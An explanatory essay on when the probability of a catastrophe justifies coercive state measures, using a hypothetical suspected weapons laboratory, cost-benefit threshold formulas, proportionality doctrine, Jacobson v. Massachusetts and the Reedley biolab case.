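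Suppose two independent signs have raised the probability that the laboratory is running a weapons project to 67%, and that inspectors would find proof in nine out of ten real projects. If they search it and find nothing, the probability falls to about 17%, which is still far higher than for an ordinary laboratory. The inspectors should not belong to the agency that raised the alarm, since its officers may want to prove themselves right. If the owner refuses to let them in, this counts only somewhat against him, because innocent companies also have secrets. Saddam obstructed inspectors partly because he wanted to look strong.

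Investigators cannot always inspect without alerting the suspect, and collecting more evidence takes time. British and American agencies spent years watching the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to other countries. They delayed acting to learn who his customers were, while one customer, Libya, continued to make progress. In October 2003 they had a ship bound for Libya diverted and found parts for enriching uranium on board. Searching the cargo tested their conclusions directly and put innocent people at much less risk than attacking a factory would have.

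Finally, officials should write down in advance what would change their minds. The CIA's nuclear analysts later said that only specific information from a very well-placed, reliable source could have persuaded them that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. If they had written this down in 2002, their superiors could have seen that almost nothing was likely to change the analysts' minds. Before the police search the laboratory, they should record what they expect to find if the owner is making a weapon, what they expect to find if he is making vaccines, and which results would lead them to drop the case. If they then find an ordinary vaccine workshop behind the hidden door, they cannot easily treat its ordinary appearance as proof that he has disguised it well.

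## How likely a catastrophe must be before coercion is justified

The probability that the laboratory is making a weapon is 4.3% if the police know only about the hidden rooms, and about 67% if they also have a second, independent sign of a weapon. Neither figure is high enough for a criminal court to convict and punish the owner, but the police may only want to look inside the hidden rooms. How sure they need to be depends on how many people the weapon could kill and on what they plan to do.

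### The action threshold

Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, and *L* the expected loss if it is real and nobody intervenes. No measure works perfectly, so let *e* be the share of that loss that a measure averts. On average, the measure then prevents a loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It also has an ordinary cost *C*, such as lost work, distress and delayed research, and a misuse cost *A*, the expected harm from officials later using the same power for other purposes. The measure does more good than harm if

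*p* × *e* × *L* > *C* + *A*

Dividing both sides by *e* × *L* gives the action threshold, the probability above which the measure is worth using:

*p*\* = (*C* + *A*) / (*e* × *L*)

The gains and harms must be measured in the same unit, here lives. All the figures for the laboratory are illustrative. Suppose a real weapons project would kill 1,000 people on average, perhaps because it has a 90% chance of failing and a 10% chance of killing 10,000. The police could seal the building for a few days, without detaining anyone, while independent inspectors search it. This sealed inspection would prevent 80% of the expected deaths, and its two harms together would be as bad as losing 0.6 lives.

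Economists convert money into lives using what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life. At that rate, 0.6 lives are valued at about $7 million.

The threshold probability for the inspection is 0.6 / (0.8 × 1,000), or 0.075%. At a probability of 4.3%, the inspection saves an expected 34.4 lives and does harm equivalent to 0.6 lives, so the police should clearly go ahead. They could even inspect any flagged laboratory at the starting probability of one in 1,000. They should not inspect a laboratory where they have already looked for hidden rooms and found none, because its probability is only about 0.01%.

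The police could instead raid the laboratory, seize its contents and detain the owner and staff. Suppose this averts 90% of the loss and costs the equivalent of 10 lives. Compared with leaving the laboratory alone, the raid is worthwhile above 1.1%, so at 4.3% it seems to pass. But the police can also choose the inspection, and the raid has to be better than that. With 1 for the milder measure and 2 for the harsher one, the test becomes

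*p* × (*e*₂ − *e*₁) × *L* > (*C*₂ + *A*₂) − (*C*₁ + *A*₁)

If the probability of a catastrophe is 4.3%, the raid on average saves 4.3 more lives than the inspection but causes 9.4 more deaths, so the police should inspect. The raid becomes the better choice above 9.4%. At 67%, it saves 67 more lives and still causes 9.4 more deaths, so the police should clearly raid.

| Measure | Net lives saved at 4.3% | Net lives saved at 67% |
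|---|---|---|
| Leave the laboratory alone | 0 | 0 |
| Sealed inspection | 33.8 | 535.4 |
| Raid with detentions | 28.7 | 593.0 |

If the two signs could share an innocent cause, the probability was only about 7.5%. That is below the 9.4% threshold for detention, so whether the police should detain anyone depends on whether the signs are independent.

The same comparison applies to natural disasters. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner imagines a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century, or 2,500 a year on average. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (Posner, 2006), he argues that sirens, public education and better emergency services would save many of these lives at a reasonable cost. Moving people away from the coast would save even more, but Posner thinks that in most places the cost would exceed the benefit.

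A safeguard also reduces risk by less when another is already in place. Shulman and Thornley give an example in which either of two safeguards would halve a 1% risk. The first one a government adopts removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter of a point, because less risk is left. Officials who have already inspected a laboratory should therefore judge a raid by how much further it would reduce the risk.

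### When the loss is enormous

A thousand deaths is a modest figure for an epidemic. If a real weapons project would kill a million people, the probability above which a raid is better than an inspection falls from 9.4% to 0.0094%, or about one in 10,600. A laboratory where officials have looked for hidden rooms and found none still has about a one in 9,800 chance of being a weapons project. That is above the threshold, so the police could raid it even though the evidence suggests it is innocent. If the loss is a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 10.6 million, and officials could hardly ever show that a laboratory was safe enough to leave alone.

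An informant can also raise *L* without offering any new evidence. If the former employee says that the weapon could kill a million people instead of 1,000, the expected benefit of a raid becomes 1,000 times larger. Officials can correct for this by asking how likely a disaster of that size is, since most weapons projects would kill far fewer people or fail. The correction works only if the probability falls about as fast as the claimed loss grows. If it falls more slowly, officials end up basing their decision on the largest disaster anyone can imagine, however unlikely it is, which philosophers call fanaticism.

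The best-known political version of this reasoning is the "one percent doctrine", which the journalist Ron Suskind attributes to Dick Cheney, then US vice-president. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind reads his account of a November 2001 meeting. The CIA had learned that al-Qaeda's leaders had met Pakistani nuclear scientists in Afghanistan shortly before the September 11 attacks. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty". According to Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, he called this kind of threat a "low-probability, high-impact event".

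Acting on a 1% chance can be right. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance of it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, which would justify expensive precautions. But treating a 1% chance as a certainty makes every measure look 100 times as useful as it is. At 1%, the raid on the laboratory prevents nine expected deaths and does harm equivalent to 10. Officials who treated the threat as certain would credit the raid with preventing 900 deaths, and might accept a measure that did as much harm as hundreds of deaths. They would also see no point in inspecting first, because they would think they already knew the threat was real.

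Cheney reportedly added that the matter was "not about our analysis", and Suskind objects that the doctrine separated analysis from action. Cheney may have meant only that the agencies should investigate weak leads as hard as strong ones. That would often be sensible, because investigating usually does much less harm than attacking or detaining people.

Bostrom considers a harsher policy, under which a state jails people in advance whenever unreliable indicators suggest a more than 1% chance that they will try to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few cities had been ruined, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also mentions a milder policy, barring the suspects from the necessary equipment and materials. But comparing the two policies does little to protect the suspects when a city of a million people is at stake. If jailing them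 averts one percentage point more of the loss than the ban does, then for every real plotter it saves 10,000 more lives and imprisons a hundred innocent people.

### Precautionary principles

Many legal systems have adopted some version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against a danger before anyone has proved it. In its strong form, people who create a possible risk must show that it is acceptable, and the government should regulate them even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. Under this form, the laboratory's owner would have to prove that he was not making a weapon.

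The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects this version in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), arguing that it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. Closing the laboratory might delay a vaccine, and a government that can close laboratories without evidence might close a critic's business next. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein agrees that it makes sense to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, much as people buy insurance, but nobody can insure against the risks of every option at once.

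Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends a narrower rule that calls for precautions against the worst case when the outcome could be catastrophic. He gives three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And people sometimes face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning they can't assign probabilities to the outcomes.

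The first two reasons fit the threshold formula well, because both describe ways officials might ignore its result. Uncertainty is a harder problem, since without a value for *p* there seems to be nothing to calculate. One response is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which works when only one option could end in disaster. But if leaving the laboratory alone could lead to an epidemic and routinely raiding laboratories could lead to tyranny, the police still have to estimate how likely each outcome is.

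The police can often manage with a rough estimate of *p*. The inspection is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.075%, so they don't need to choose between estimates of 2% and 20% to decide on it. They would need to choose before a raid, because its threshold of 9.4% lies between those two estimates. Harsh measures therefore usually require better evidence about *p* as well as a higher *p*.

### Estimating very small probabilities

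Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004) applies cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end civilisation. *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review, explains the book's main tool, "inverse cost-benefit analysis". This method divides what a government spends each year on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right.

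For example, Posner put the loss from a worst-case bioterrorist attack on the United States at $1 quadrillion, including 100 million deaths. The country was spending about $2 billion a year on prevention, which would be the right amount if the yearly probability of such an attack were two in a million. Posner thought the probability was much higher, so the government should do more. Parson guessed that it was between one in 10,000 and one in 100. Even the low end of that range is 50 times the break-even figure, so the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate.

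However, Posner's method leaves out *e*, the share of the loss that a measure would avert. Parson points out that if no available measure can make a disaster less likely, the right amount to spend on preventing it is nothing, however terrible it would be. A large *L* is a reason to look hard for a measure that works, but it isn't evidence that any particular measure does.

The method also gives unstable answers when the probability is very small. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States in 2000, some of the public worried that it might start a chain reaction that would destroy the Earth. Most experts thought this vanishingly unlikely. Posner valued the collider's benefits, net of building and running costs, at $400 million. With a one in ten million chance of disaster each year, the expected loss came to $500 million, so the collider was not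 worth running. But a team at CERN, the European physics laboratory, had put the upper limit at one in 500 million a year, which reduces the expected loss to $10 million and reverses the conclusion. With the lowest limit that a Brookhaven team calculated, the expected loss is $10,000.

Posner also tried discounting unlikely deaths. When the chance of death was below one in a million, he valued a life at about a hundredth of the usual figure. This made small probabilities matter less, but only by treating human extinction as a smaller loss than the death of a quarter of humanity. An asteroid that killed everyone on Earth counted as a loss of $600 trillion, while a smaller but more probable one that killed 1.5 billion people counted as $3 quadrillion, five times as much. Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for the discount persuasive.

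Officials also shouldn't treat a probability as zero because they can't measure it. Suppose that estimates of one in 500,000 and one in 500 million seem equally credible. Their average is about one in a million, which is half the higher estimate and 500 times the lower one. Poor information can therefore strengthen the case for acting. But officials who compare thousands of suspects will act on those with the highest estimates, which are the most likely to be too high.

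One safeguard is to add up the estimates and check whether the total is believable. If 100 of the 100,000 flagged laboratories are weapons projects and each would kill a million people, officials are predicting 100 million deaths unless somebody intervenes. Known attempts by non-state groups have killed very few people. Even an illustrative *L* of 1,000 implies 100,000 deaths. New technology could make the future much worse than the past, but officials who rely on that should say so and give their reasons.

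### Counting only ordinary benefits

Shulman and Thornley think governments should do much more to prevent catastrophes and can justify doing so without appealing to astronomical losses. They are responding to some longtermists, people especially concerned with the long-term future, who argue that human extinction would be an overwhelming loss because a vast number of future people would never exist. On this view, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth almost any sacrifice today. Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots", because governments that followed it would impose extreme burdens that most citizens would reject.

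Their own calculation counts only American lives. It covers a set of precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these precautions would reduce the chance of a disaster killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the official range, this is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for a decade reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

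The weakest step is the 0.1-point estimate, which combines *p* and *e* in a single judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining 1,000 worlds that fit the present evidence and asking whether the precautions would prevent a disaster in at least one of them. It seems plausible that they would, but nobody can test this. Shulman and Thornley have firmer evidence for precautions against pandemics. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so this argument doesn't rely on guesses about unprecedented events.

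Their result doesn't carry over directly to coercion. Better vaccines, protective equipment and laboratory training cost mostly money, and a future government could do little harm with them, whereas the harm from misuse must also be counted against a raid. Leaving out future generations, so that *L* is the eight billion or so people now alive, also restrains the police less than one might expect, because the raid still beats the inspection at any probability above about one in 85 million.

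Parson notes that Posner drops cost-benefit analysis without comment when he discusses measures that restrict liberty, such as police powers and limits on research, and relies instead on his intuition that defenders of civil liberties exaggerate the harm. In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of the book, Posner suggests that lawyers who exaggerate it may be making a catastrophe more likely.

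Past deaths are a poor guide to the chance of a nuclear attack. In a 2005 online discussion, someone told Posner that they were probably more likely to be killed by a car than by a terrorist, and he asked how they could know that. Crooked Timber's *Posner forgets himself again* (2005) accused him of abandoning the cost-benefit methods that had made him famous, but his question was fair. Shulman and Thornley estimate that an American is about ten times as likely to die in a global catastrophe over the next decade as in a car accident. But the same doubt applies to the abuse of police powers, because the record of past governments can't rule out a terrible one in the future.

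### When misuse could be catastrophic too

With *A* fixed at a few lives, a large enough *L* will always outweigh it. But *A* grows with *L* if, as in the earlier example, the power could lead to a dictatorship as deadly as the epidemic. Let *q* be the amount by which it raises the chance of one. The ordinary costs then hardly matter, *L* appears on both sides and cancels out, and the test is roughly

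*p* × *e* > *q*

The size of the epidemic no longer determines by itself whether coercion is justified. A power that would avert 90% of a threat with a one in 10,000 chance of being real fails this test if it raises the chance of dictatorship by more than nine in 100,000.

A single raid is unlikely to bring down a democracy, but a rule that allowed raids at a probability of one in 10,600 would cover all 100,000 flagged laboratories. The police would raid 99,900 innocent ones. They would need a large force, which would become used to detaining people on almost no evidence. That force would be much easier to misuse than one that raids a few laboratories on strong evidence. The risk of misuse therefore rises as the threshold falls, and officials who count only the risk from the next raid will set the threshold too low.

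This argument also has limits, because an official who wants a raid can choose a low value for *q*. Preventing an attack also protects liberty. Parson expects a catastrophic terrorist attack to lead to restrictions far more severe than any that governments were then proposing, so *L* should include the freedom people would lose after an attack.

Bostrom argues that building a surveillance system could even reduce the risk of misuse, because a system built carefully in calm times might prevent a government from building a worse one in a panic. He accepts that any such system creates a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on, and he doesn't say which effect is larger. According to Shulman and Thornley, when longtermists ask for new powers, people may similarly fear that longtermists with poorly accountable power would sacrifice the present generation for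 future ones. Shulman and Thornley recommend that longtermists commit in advance to policies that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

### The value of waiting

So far the police have had to decide at once. Often they could wait a week and know more. Suppose that they can't inspect the laboratory without alerting the owner, so they must choose between a raid today and a decision next week, when a reliable test will show whether the threat is real. Let *r* be the chance that a real weapon is used during that week. By waiting, the police avoid the cost of raiding an innocent laboratory, which is worth (1 − *p*) × (*C* + *A*) on average. They also risk being too late, which costs *r* × *p* × *e* × *L*. They should wait if

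*r* < (1 − *p*) × (*C* + *A*) / (*p* × *e* × *L*)

If the chance that the laboratory is guilty is 4.3%, waiting prevents unnecessary harm equivalent to 9.6 deaths. The police should then wait unless the chance that a guilty laboratory would attack that week is above about 25%. If the chance of guilt is 67%, waiting prevents harm equivalent to only 3.3 deaths, because the laboratory is probably guilty, and the police should wait only if the chance of an attack is below about 0.5%. If the weapon would kill a million people and the chance of guilt is 4.3%, they should wait only if the chance of an attack is below about one in 4,000.

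Waiting helps only if new evidence is coming, could change the decision, and will arrive while the police can still act on it. Bostrom warns that governments might get only hours or days of notice of a new and easy method of mass destruction, too little time to build a system for stopping it. Politicians who dislike paying for precautions can also delay indefinitely by calling for more evidence. The police can guard against this by setting a date for the decision.

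The risk of irreversible harm is a reason to act early, but not always to take the harshest measure. When regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), they should "buy an option" to prevent it later, which means accepting a small burden now to keep that choice open. The police could post officers outside the laboratory to check everything that leaves. If the test clears the owner, they withdraw the officers and compensate the owner for the disruption. If it confirms the weapon, they are ready to go in.

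Coercion can be irreversible too. The state can compensate someone it wrongly jails for a night, but it can't bring back a person whom officers shoot by mistake, and it may be unable to replace years of research that they destroy. A permanent new police power may also be hard to repeal. The irreversibility of an epidemic is therefore a good reason to take early measures that can be undone, but a much weaker reason to take irreversible ones.

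### Acts that no benefit can buy

All these calculations assume that saving enough expected lives can justify any measure. Many people reject this because they think a state must not torture a suspect or kill an innocent person, whatever it expects to gain. Counting torture as a very great harm in the formula would not satisfy them, because a large enough *L* would still outweigh it. Harcourt, a law professor, notes that Posner's later book *Not a Suicide Pact* defends coercive interrogation "up to and including torture". People who rule out torture reject any method that can lead to that conclusion.

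They also have a practical argument. Frightened officials can nearly always imagine a disaster large enough to justify what they want to do, and few people can check their figures in time. If torture is permitted whenever the stakes are high enough, officials will too often decide that they are. An absolute ban protects people against such mistakes, including honest ones. Someone who thinks only consequences matter could support the ban for this reason.

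The drawback of an absolute ban is that it applies even when officials are right. If torturing one person were the only way to save a million lives, a government that kept to the ban would let a million people die. Some philosophers therefore hold that rights give way when the stakes are extremely high, but not whenever violating them would save more lives than it took. This resembles the lesser-evil standard for harming people who are not responsible for a threat. One could express it by requiring the benefits to be, say, ten times the harms. In the laboratory case, the raid would then beat the inspection only at probabilities above 94%, and even the two independent signs would not be enough. But with a million lives at stake, the threshold would be about 0.1%, so a fixed multiple would still allow coercion at very low probabilities when the possible losses are enormous.

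Absolute rights also can't forbid every act that might harm an innocent person. Any search might harm one, so a state that could never take that risk could not have a police force. Absolute rights have to forbid only particular kinds of act, such as torture or deliberately killing someone who threatens nobody, and leave other acts to be judged by the threshold.

Even the permitted acts need more than a majority's approval. Shulman and Thornley base their method largely on what citizens would pay for their own safety, which is reasonable for a tax that nearly everyone shares. But the burden of a raid falls on a few people, and their neighbours might gladly accept it because they would not be detained themselves. The owner's own claims must therefore count in *C* at full weight until there is good evidence that he is responsible for a threat. At 4.3% he is probably innocent, so the police should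 plan the inspection on the assumption that they will probably owe him an apology and compensation.

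## Choosing the mildest measure that would work

So far the police have compared leaving the laboratory alone, inspecting it under seal, and raiding it. A real government has many more options, from asking people for paperwork to detaining them, and a court may later ask why it did not choose a gentler one. Judges in Germany, Israel and many other countries decide such cases using the proportionality test. Under this test, a measure that limits a right must have a legitimate aim, be able to achieve it, be the mildest measure that would work, and do enough good to justify the harm to rights.

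### The four steps

Preventing an epidemic is a legitimate aim, so a government passes the first step easily unless the epidemic is a pretext, say for closing a critic's business. The second step is to check whether the measure would help at all. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) gives the example of a German law that required people to pass a shooting examination before hunting with falcons. The Federal Constitutional Court struck it down because a shooting test does nothing to promote good falconry. Few laws fail this step, since most help at least a little.

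The third step, necessity, is to check whether a milder measure would work as well. Germany once banned Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses made of puffed rice because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The court held that the ban was unlawful because a label would protect shoppers equally well and restrict sellers less. Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, describes the rule as a duty to choose the means that limits the right least from those that may advance the purpose. In a lecture reported in Columbia Law School's *Justice Barak, Former President of Israeli Supreme Court, Addresses Human Rights*, Barak said that the milder measure must be equally effective. Otherwise, a polite letter to the laboratory's owner would rule out any harsher measure just because it might help slightly.

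In the earlier figures, the inspection averts 80% of the expected deaths and the raid averts 90%. The raid passes the necessity step because the inspection is less effective, even though at a 4.3% chance of guilt the raid's extra harm outweighs its extra benefit.

Only the last step, balancing, can rule it out. *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)* (Barak, 2012) calls this the most important of the tests. In the lecture, Barak described it as weighing the law's "marginal benefit" to the nation against its "marginal damage" to rights. If judges assess both relative to the next mildest measure, they are making the same comparison the police made between the raid and the inspection.

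### Putting weights on rights

Alexy's rule for the last step is that the more a measure damages one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. To make this more precise, he proposes a Weight Formula:

*W*₁,₂ = (*I*₁ × *W*₁ × *R*₁) / (*I*₂ × *W*₂ × *R*₂)

The top line describes the right that the measure limits, and the bottom line describes the principle that it protects. *I* is how seriously each would be impaired if the other took priority, *W* is its importance in the abstract, and *R* is how reliable the factual assumptions are. Alexy scores *I* as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. If the result is above 1, the right takes priority. If it is below 1, the measure may go ahead. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and the state may choose whether to adopt the measure.

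Alexy applies this to a case about the German satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic army reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple". A lower court ordered the magazine to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court treated the damages as a serious interference with free expression. It thought "born murderer", part of a running joke about several people's names, caused the officer moderate harm at most. With the other factors equal, the result is 4/2, so the magazine won on that point. The court judged "cripple" to be seriously humiliating, which gives 4/4, and it let the lower court's decision on that word stand.

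In the laboratory case, the result depends mainly on *R*, the reliability of the evidence. Elsewhere Alexy scores reliable assumptions as 1, plausible ones as 1/2, and those that are merely not evidently false as 1/4. Suppose that liberty and life have equal abstract weight, which is generous to the owner. Detaining him is a serious interference and an epidemic would be a serious harm, so both score 4. If the evidence is very weak, the result for detention is 4 / (4 × 1/4) = 4, so the police may not detain him. An inspection is only a light interference, so its result is 1, which leaves the choice to the state. If the evidence is plausible, the result for inspection is 1/2, which makes it clearly lawful, while the result for detention is 2, and it remains unlawful unless the evidence is reliable.

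The size of the disaster has little effect on the formula's result. A thousand deaths and a million deaths both count as serious, unless the judge changes the abstract weights. This stops officials from winning every case by describing a bigger catastrophe. But it also means a court would treat a leak that could kill a dozen people much like one that could kill a whole city, which seems wrong.

Critics object that judges can reach any result they like this way. Peixoto points out in *Robert Alexy's balancing* that judges decide which principles to balance, what the constitution's words mean and how much each principle weighs, and concludes that the method does not control these powers. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes another complaint, which Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde made forcefully in the 1990s. He thought judges who review laws for proportionality take over decisions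 that belong to parliament.

Alexy replies that each number stands for a claim, such as "this interference is serious", and that a judge has to justify the claim with arguments. A stalemate also leaves the legislature free to decide. But the objection has some force. Whether the owner goes to jail may depend on whether a judge calls the 67% chance of guilt "reliable" or only "plausible". The formula doesn't determine which word is right, but it does require the judge to choose one in public, where the owner's lawyers can attack the choice. *How to compare the length of lines to the weight of stones* adds that the criticism matters in practice only if there is a convincing alternative. One alternative is for judges to defer to officials unless a decision is plainly unreasonable, and American courts have long done something similar.

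### Jacobson v. Massachusetts

In 1902 smallpox was spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The city's board of health ordered free vaccination for every inhabitant who had not been successfully vaccinated in the previous five years. A resident named Jacobson refused, saying that a vaccination in childhood had made him very ill. A court fined him five dollars. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine by seven votes to two in *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905).

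The ruling left the choice of method largely to the legislature. Some doctors rejected vaccination, but the court held that lawmakers could choose between the two medical opinions, and that judges should not overrule them just because another method might have been better. It said judges should step in only if a health law had no "real or substantial relation" to health, or plainly violated constitutional rights. This test is much weaker than the necessity step, under which the German sweet makers won by pointing to a better method.

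In *Jacobson*, the Court upheld a fine for refusing vaccination, though Jacobson could be held until he paid it. The Court did not approve vaccination by force. The justices also said courts could protect an adult whose health made vaccination dangerous, and could stop measures that were arbitrary or went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. Jacobson lost partly because he had not offered to prove that he was unfit for vaccination at the time.

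Smallpox cases were also already rising in Cambridge, which nobody disputed, so the court did not have to decide how much evidence a government needs before it acts on a suspicion. It came closest when it remarked that if ship passengers had fallen ill with yellow fever or cholera during a voyage, officials could hold an apparently healthy traveller until an inspection showed that the danger had passed.

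American judges still disagree about how far *Jacobson* reaches. According to Bloomberg Law's *Justices Deny Review of Los Angeles Schools' Vaccine Mandate* (2026), the Supreme Court declined in May 2026 to review a decision upholding a school district's COVID-19 vaccination rule for employees, which the district had already withdrawn. Critics say the lower court's decision stretches *Jacobson* to cover vaccines that make an illness milder without stopping its spread, and the Supreme Court's refusal leaves that question open.

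### The Siracusa Principles

The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) are much stricter than *Jacobson*. They interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, and they place the burden of justification on the state. A government that limits a right must be responding to a pressing need, rely on objective considerations, and use means no more restrictive than its purpose requires. A limit justified on public health grounds must be aimed specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick, and the government may not use it for any other purpose.

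The principles set a higher bar for suspending rights in an emergency. A government may do so only if there is an actual or imminent danger to the life of the nation, not "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger", and only if ordinary limits on rights would not be enough. Even then, it may never torture anyone or experiment on people without their consent. It must record every detention, and it may not hold anyone indefinitely or cut detainees off from family and lawyers for more than a few days.

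In the laboratory case, a 4.3% suspicion can therefore justify an ordinary search but not emergency powers. This high bar for emergency powers does little harm even when the danger is real but not imminent, as with a weapon that will be ready in a year, because a government with good evidence can use its ordinary powers to search the building, seize the weapon and arrest the owner. The bar would cause real trouble only in a country whose ordinary law gave officials no right to enter.

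### A ladder of measures

To find the mildest measure, officials need to know their options. The table lists them roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Measure | Evidence it needs | How reversible it is | Whom it burdens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report purchases or accidents | None about any one laboratory, only that the material or work is dangerous | Almost fully, though records can leak | Everyone who handles the material, lightly |
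| Licence | The same, plus reason to think that reports are not enough | Mostly, though applicants lose time | Everyone who wants to do the work, small laboratories most |
| Inspection | None for routine visits; a specific warning sign for a targeted one | Mostly, though secrets and reputations can suffer | The owner and staff, for hours or days |
| Order to pause | A particular fault, or a serious question about particular work | Yes if short; experiments and contracts may not survive a long one | The laboratory and people waiting for its results |
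| Seizure | Good reason to think that particular items are dangerous | Yes if officials store the items safely, no if they destroy them | The owner, and anyone who would have benefited from the work |
| Closure | Serious faults across the site, or refusal to correct them | Partly; staff and customers leave | Everyone who works there, including people who did nothing wrong |
| Detention | Strong evidence about one person's intentions, or defiance of clear warnings | No; officials can release people but can't return the time | The person detained and their family |

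The order is only approximate. Seizing one freezer, for example, is milder than pausing a whole institute for a year. The gentler measures also affect far more people. If a reporting rule takes each of 100,000 laboratories one hour a year, it takes about 50 person-years of work annually. That may be worthwhile, but officials who say the rule imposes no burden because each form is short are ignoring most of the time it takes.

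Inspections can be frightening too, especially when they happen at home. Silva (2026), in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid*, reports that federal agents and hazardous-materials crews went to the home of an 18-year-old graduate in California who was doing independent cancer research. It was the second such response that year. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding over legal chemicals. If that is right, a phone call and a look at the purchase records might have been enough, at least the second time.

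### The laboratory as a weapons project and as careless research

Suppose first that the owner is making a weapon. The mildest measures on the ladder would do almost nothing to stop him. He would lie on a reporting form, and an order to pause would reveal the police's interest and give him time to move the weapon. A measure that depends on his cooperation is therefore not a milder way of achieving the aim. As before, the police should carry out the sealed inspection at 4.3%, and seize the contents and detain the owner at 67%. Even at 67%, they have little reason to detain a technician who knows only one part of the work.

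Now suppose the owner is making vaccines but stores dangerous germs unsafely. He doesn't want an epidemic either, and he will probably cooperate if someone shows him the problem. An inspector can list the faults and order him to pause the riskiest experiment until he fixes them, while the rest of the laboratory keeps working. If a freezer is failing, officials can move its contents somewhere safe. They should close the building only if the faults are widespread or the owner won't fix them, and detain him only if he carries on after a clear warning and nothing milder will stop him.

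Suddenly closing a carelessly run laboratory could make it more dangerous. The staff who know what is in the freezers would go home, and the freezers would warm up if the owner stopped paying for electricity. Someone has to look after the material until officials can move or destroy it.

The police do not know which case they are in. The sealed inspection suits both, because it doesn't depend on the owner's honesty and does little harm if he is only careless. If the inspectors look for both problems, it may also reveal which case it is.

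### The unlicensed laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022, Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, found a laboratory of this kind by accident after she noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. According to *Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a bipartisan 2023 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, workers let her in and she saw laboratory equipment, thousands of vials and about 1,000 mice. Some labels named diseases such as HIV, and the company had no licence for any of this.

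Harper told the FBI. According to local officials, the FBI closed its investigation about two months later because it believed there were no weapons of mass destruction on the site. That addressed the risk of a deliberate threat but not of an accident. The city then obtained an inspection warrant and went in on 16 March 2023. Inspectors found germs, flammable chemicals and more than 30 refrigerators and freezers on makeshift wiring, some of which had failed or were failing.

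The city could legally enter the building but lacked the expertise to judge what was inside. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had that expertise, but local officials said it would not talk to them until their congressman intervened. CDC staff visited in May and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, based only on the labels. They did not test any samples, including those in vials with coded labels or no labels, even after the city offered to pay. A CDC official later said that the law did not let the agency test a sample unless its label named a "select agent", one of the germs and toxins under the strictest federal control. The committee thought this reading of the law, which would have let anyone prevent a test by removing a label, was wrong.

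Other gaps were clearly in the law. Federal rules covered government-funded research and work with select agents, so a privately funded laboratory using other germs could fall outside both sets of rules. The committee also found no requirement that buyers of those other germs show identification, as Americans must for some cold medicines because criminals can turn an ingredient into methamphetamine. This company had bought some of its stock from respected American laboratories.

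The city went to court for permission to clear the building. A vet killed the surviving mice in April. A company representative had valued them at up to a million dollars and said they had taken six years to breed. In July, contractors began destroying the biological material, and workers reported a freezer labelled "Ebola". An official emailed the CDC, but the freezer's contents were gone before the reply came the next morning.

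Removing the vials was easy to justify, because nobody could store them safely in that warehouse. Destroying all of them untested went further than necessary, when experts could have moved a sample to a secure laboratory first. That would have protected the town just as well and kept the evidence. Because none of the vials were tested, the committee calls the danger to the public unknowable.

Federal prosecutors now give a more reassuring account. In *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California says that federal agencies traced the animals and germs to a failed attempt to make COVID-19 tests, and that they posed no risk to humans. The explanation of their purpose is plausible, since investigators had years of evidence about the business, but the claim of no risk is harder to accept because nobody tested the vials. In May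 2026 a jury convicted Jia Bei Zhu, the man behind the company, of selling more than a million COVID-19 tests by fraud and of lying to the Food and Drug Administration, not of endangering the town with germs.

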